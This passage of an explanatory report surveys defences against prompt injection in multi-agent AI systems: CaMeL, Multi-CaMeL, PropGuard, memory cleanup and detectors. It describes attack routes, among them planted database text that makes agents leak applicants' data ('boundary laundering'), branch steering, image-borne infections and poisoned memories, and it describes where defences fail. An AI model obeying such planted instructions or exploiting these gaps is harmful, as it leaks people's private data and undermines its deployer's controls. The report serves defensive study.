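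The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If a tester attacks ten scenarios 100 times each and succeeds once in each of three scenarios, the rate is 0.3% of attempts but 30% of scenarios. The second figure is more useful when an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Comparing vendors is even harder because no two of four large developers had published comparable figures in spring 2026, according to a second VentureBeat article. Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. OpenAI reported only on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Meta published no equivalent document. The highest published number may therefore belong to the company that tested most thoroughly.

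A success rate of zero needs the same care. No successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and an attacker may have thousands of documents to send or a better search program than the tester had. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success does. An email from the outreach agent counts as one success whether it contains one line about one rival or has the entire store attached.

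## Which defences cut the dependencies, and at what cost?

A company can seldom just remove a dangerous link between its agents, because the agents usually need it for useful work too. In the hiring system, for example, the outreach agent reads the store of summaries so that it can write a sensible invitation. A defence has to stop the attacker's influence somewhere along the path and still let the invitation go out. It can block planted text on the way in, limit what the text influences once inside, limit what the last agent may do, or detect the damage and repair it.

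*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested measures of all these kinds on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. It tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role. The agents already had instructions to refuse such requests. The table shows the success rate for each attack route.

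| Defence | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitised inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

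Most measures work well on one route and poorly on the others. Sanitising, which checks each message's format and length and runs a classifier to detect instructions, cut attacks through tool outputs by more than three-quarters. It did not reduce attacks through messages between agents, even though it checked those messages too. Limiting each agent's tools stopped agents from using tools outside their roles but could not stop one agent from misleading another.

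Paul and Nandy report that the four measures together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But their figures for the four routes average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, and some don't correspond to a whole number of attempts (2.8% of 200 would be 5.6), so the large drop is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old, and the attackers didn't adapt their texts to the new defences.

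The measures added 225 milliseconds to a run of about five seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than this delay. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of runs with 15 messages would contain at least one false alarm.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this message, but a compromised agent can still sign a false message, as in the hospital system. An honest agent can also sign a false message if it repeats a false statement. If the parser in the hiring system copies a sentence planted by an attacker into its summary and signs the summary, the signature is valid even though the summary contains the attacker's sentence.

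This makes the 2.8% in the table hard to explain. In one of the four attacks through messages, a compromised agent with a valid key puts instructions into its own output. If signing had left this attack at its original 36%, the average for the four would be at least 9%. Perhaps the tests inserted the text from outside, without the agent's key, or the provenance record helped.

The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it was working on and every earlier contributor. A recipient could see from it that the parser's summary came from an applicant's file, but the recipient also has to act on that information. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore proposes turning the verified origin into a label that stays attached to the content, and checking the label before any protected operation.

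### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, passes them on to everything derived from that data, and checks them before an action is taken. The best-known version for AI agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

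1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address inherits the email's labels.
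4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule written in code. If the recipient is on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Planted text in the email can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives that text. Willison's 2023 design used the same two models but no labels, so the reminder would have gone to the attacker's address. In CaMeL, the rule in the last step catches the wrong address.

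The protection comes from code, so it doesn't depend on whether a model detects the attack. But somebody has to write and update the rules, and Willison worries that users who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it. Suppose a company requires a recruiter's approval before any invitation goes out, and the planning model writes a program that omits this step. The system might read and rank 500 résumés before the rule stops the first email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It works out the paths the program could take, looks for one that breaks a rule, and sends that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

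### Why protected agents can form an unprotected system

CaMeL was designed for one agent. In October, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested several agents that each ran it (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An orchestrator could call one agent to read a database and another to send messages. All three used GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the system to summarise the job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data elsewhere.

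The attack did not change the plans that the database agent and the orchestrator followed. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model handled the planted text as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

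They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where one agent reads untrusted data and users can ask agents to pass on what they find. If the agent that reads the data has a subordinate, it can put the data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, it can return the data to the superior, which can include it in its next request. Either way, an agent's plan comes to depend on the attacker's text.

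The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which that model can use in its program but can't read. The request to the messaging agent becomes "send the provided content to the recipient", and the summary is sent separately with its labels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

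Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on MultiAgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it alone, and none with Multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine of the 4,745 attacks, and all nine involved boundary laundering.

The attacks in this benchmark are fairly weak, so the guarantee rests mainly on the design. Without protection, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The test therefore can't show that GPT-5.5 needed protection. An attacker who targeted the boundary between agents would probably beat individually protected agents more than 0.2% of the time.

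#### What the protection costs

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL separately on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points, for a total loss of almost 25. The total loss was about 14 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the failures came from having to plan before seeing any data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can fetch the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the change.

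#### What it leaves open

An attacker can still choose among the steps a plan already contains. If the program invites only applicants who score above 80, planted text that raises a score above 80 will produce an invitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The interpreter also fails to track some indirect influence. For example, a value may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined whether the program changed it.

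Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior. It doesn't yet cover agents that message one another as equals or communicate through shared state. The hiring system's agents communicate through shared state, because they read and write a common store. The company could extend the same principle by keeping labels attached to everything in the store and never letting stored text into an agent's instructions, but nobody has proved that this would be enough.

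#### When everything carries every label

Labels can spread until they block ordinary work. Suppose each applicant's file is labelled so that only that applicant and the company's staff may read it. Text from two applicants' files may then go only to staff, since only they may read both. This rule would have stopped the outreach agent from sending one applicant the notes on another. A strict version would also stop it from sending a plain invitation, because the decision to invite someone depends on every applicant's file.

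*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests using labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. A plain invitation reveals very little about the other applicants, so such a system might let it through.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers two other remedies. One is to arrange the agents so that less data mixes, for instance by giving each résumé to a separate agent. The other is declassification, in which a person or a fixed rule removes a label under stated conditions. A recruiter might approve the list of names and release only a "yes" or "no" for each applicant. An attacker then has a reason to target that approval, especially if the recruiter relies on summaries from the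 store.

### Limiting the last agent

A company can restrict the agent that would do the harm instead of changing the earlier links. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends looking for agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can leak data after reading one malicious document, and removing any one of them prevents that attack.

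The outreach agent has all three. Removing its access to notes on other applicants, the repair identified using the attack tree, would limit its work little, since it rarely needs those notes to invite one person. A general assistant that reads its owner's inbox and answers the mail would lose much more from a similar restriction. The Frontier Model Forum also discusses granting a permission for one task and withdrawing it afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks because someone or something has to grant it again each time.

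Such limits hold no matter how the attacker got in, just as a price floor holds no matter how persuasive the buyer was. But both still allow bad decisions within the limit, so an agent that may invite applicants can still invite the wrong one.

Human approval can cover some of these cases, particularly when an action is important and hard to reverse. But a person can't realistically review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence one another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight if people just click through them.

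### Detecting an attack and repairing the damage

Two defences from May 2026 are designed to undo the effects of attacks that get through. One of them, PropGuard, works on a team of agents that exchange messages in rounds. It records each agent's state in each round and links that state to the later ones it influenced. A small model gives every response a risk score, and a second model starts from the most suspicious responses and explores the states linked to them. A language model then judges which of these states are harmful.

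PropGuard treats a harmful state as a source if no other harmful state led to it. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory or calling a tool again, and then reruns the later steps that depended on them.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, PropGuard, which repairs harmful states, on four arrangements of agents and five kinds of attack. Without a defence, the attacks compromised 23 to 56% of agents, depending on the test. PropGuard reduced this to between 5 and 21%. The team as a whole withstood the attack in 75 to 97% of tasks with PropGuard, compared with 43 to 77% without it. When the researchers cut the harmful states out instead of repairing them, the team's success rate against attacks was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, probably because removing a message also removes the useful information in it.

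The defender in these tests could see every message, memory and tool output. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the exploring model had learned from simulated attacks whose spread the researchers already knew. PropGuard intervened after three rounds of discussion. The agents can still redo their discussion at that point, but an email may already have been sent. Rerunning a step that places an order could also place it twice, unless the company holds such actions until the check is complete.

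#### Looking for agents that repeat themselves

The other defence needs access to much less information. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested it against doctored images that spread from agent to agent. Each agent keeps an album of images and picks one to discuss in each conversation. The attacker designs an image that agents pick almost regardless of the topic, so it soon reaches the next agent's album.

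Before talking to anyone else, each agent simulates conversations between several invented characters. A healthy agent picks different images for different characters and says different things about them, while an infected one keeps picking the same image. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the defence deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting the suspicious parts until only a few images remain, which it deletes.

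Without the defence, the attack eventually infected every agent in groups of 128. With it, no more than seven were infected, and in most tests none were. In a separate test of the repairs, the defence removed 97.7% of the doctored images but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones. The simulations roughly doubled the running time.

The defence wrongly flagged 6 to 7% of healthy agents. If only 1% of agents were infected, roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. Résumé detectors have the same problem. The main model tested was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is small and old. The method also relies on the attack making agents repetitive. A false note about one supplier would affect only conversations about that supplier, so the defence would probably miss it.

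### Undoing poisoned shared state

Suppose the purchasing department deletes the supplier's remark from its notes. The agents may already have copied the remark into a weekly summary, a search index and a list of lessons learned. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such copies as the main reason deletion fails, because an agent can later read a copy and write the remark back into the notes.

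According to *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), restoring yesterday's backup repairs the database but leaves the corrupted reasoning in the context of any agent that has already read the note. The department would also have to restart those agents, or at least remove the conclusions they drew from the note.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memories, compares seven ways of removing malicious entries from a memory store. The test adds 30 malicious entries and scores each method on the share of them it removes, the share of useful entries it keeps, and how well it prevents the malicious ones from returning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first two, multiplied by the third. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A method that scored 0.8 on all three measures would score 0.64 overall.

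The best method also got 0.64 overall. It deleted every entry from an untrusted source, which is possible only if the store records where its entries came from. None of the automatic methods that preserved the rest of the store could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source. Deleting the entry would also delete the genuine information, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

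If the source is unknown, the department has to work backwards from the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the bad behaviour, looks for memories that don't fit with the others, and ranks the most suspicious for removal. In its tests, this made later attacks much less successful. But the audit can start only after somebody notices the harm, and a subtly distorted decision may never be noticed.

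*From Agent Traces to Trust* still lists recovery as an open problem. It also raises the question of whether a company can remove a poisoned memory without destroying the evidence of what happened. One option is to move the memory to an archive that investigators can read but agents can't. None of these methods can recall the email that disclosed the prices.

### Can these rules stop a persuasive lie?

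An attacker can give an agent false information about the task it already has, but much of the work on defences assumes that an attack gives the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a buyer who disputes a purchase and cites an invented refund policy in the evidence. The agent still does its assigned task of resolving the dispute, but pays too much.

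In tests run in November, each attack aimed at the same harmful result but changed a different part of the decision, such as the agent's goal, its rules or its beliefs about the current situation. Without a defence, false rules, false claims about the available actions and false claims about the situation all worked better on average than attempts to change the goal. A defence that scores well against attempts to change the goal may therefore protect much less than its score suggests.

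Detectors of suspicious text have little evidence to work with. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compared pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, which made a request appropriate in one version and inappropriate in the other. The detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Information-flow control doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose CaMeL's second model reads a résumé and returns a score, which carries an "untrusted" label. If the rules forbid decisions based on untrusted data, the company can't consider any applicant. If the rules allow such decisions, a score inflated by a false degree counts as much as one based on a truthful résumé, because both have the same source and the same label.

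The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to all false content. Zhang and colleagues define an attack by whether its source had the authority to decide the matter. An applicant may describe his own experience but may not set the employer's requirements. A company can therefore take the requirements only from its own records, and have the model that reads résumés return a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, for ordinary software to compare. Self-praise and false notices about the job are then much less able to affect the result, though an applicant could still give a false number of years.

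*Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) offers a test for material that should have no influence on a model's decision. The model decides once with all the entries and again without those from unauthorised sources. If the decision changes, those entries were probably responsible. The test requires at least one extra query, and it helps only when the company can do without the entries. In hiring, for example, the company can't remove the résumé because it needs it to judge the applicant.

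False claims don't always sway agents. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that some code had already passed an audit made little difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. The models could check the code themselves. The medical checker can likewise compare an opinion with the patient's findings. A model has nothing to compare an invented degree with, so somebody has to check with the university.

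### When the agents belong to different organisations

The company that owns the whole hiring system can use all these defences. The table shows who is responsible for what when recruitment agencies instead submit candidates through their own agents. It follows the Frontier Model Forum's division of responsibility among model developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
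|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Know which data each employer considers private |
| Employer, as deployer | Limit tools, label incoming data, keep logs, clean its own store | See how an agency's agent produced a message |
| Tool provider | Record where data came from and document what each tool returns | Control how the employer combines its tools |
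| Recruitment agency, as third party | Sign messages and report their sources | Make the employer check either |
| Recruiter, as user | Grant and withdraw permissions, approve invitations | Review every message between agents |

CaMeL depends on the tool provider's documentation. Its planning model has to write its program before it reads any data, so it needs a description of the form each tool's output will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks before the protected agents could work reasonably well.

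Defences that an employer can apply to its own agents are the easiest to use across organisations. For example, the employer can restrict its outreach agent's tools without anyone else's agreement. Each organisation could also run the foresight-guided defence separately, because it needs only an agent's own history and images. Signatures require the agencies and the employer to agree on whose keys to trust. PropGuard would need everyone's messages and memories, which competing agencies are unlikely to share.

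Multi-CaMeL would need a compatible interpreter on both sides, and the employer would have to trust the labels it received. A hostile agency could label an applicant's text as its own trusted instruction. The safe policy is to treat everything from outside as untrusted, regardless of its label, and to let outside labels add restrictions but never remove them. The employer then loses some useful work from honest agencies, because it treats their instructions as untrusted too.

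Recovery is the hardest defence to share between organisations. If the employer has already sent a poisoned summary to three agencies, it can clean its own store but not theirs. It can tell them which message to distrust if it kept a record of what it sent to whom. An agency that passed the summary on would need the same kind of record to warn the next recipient.
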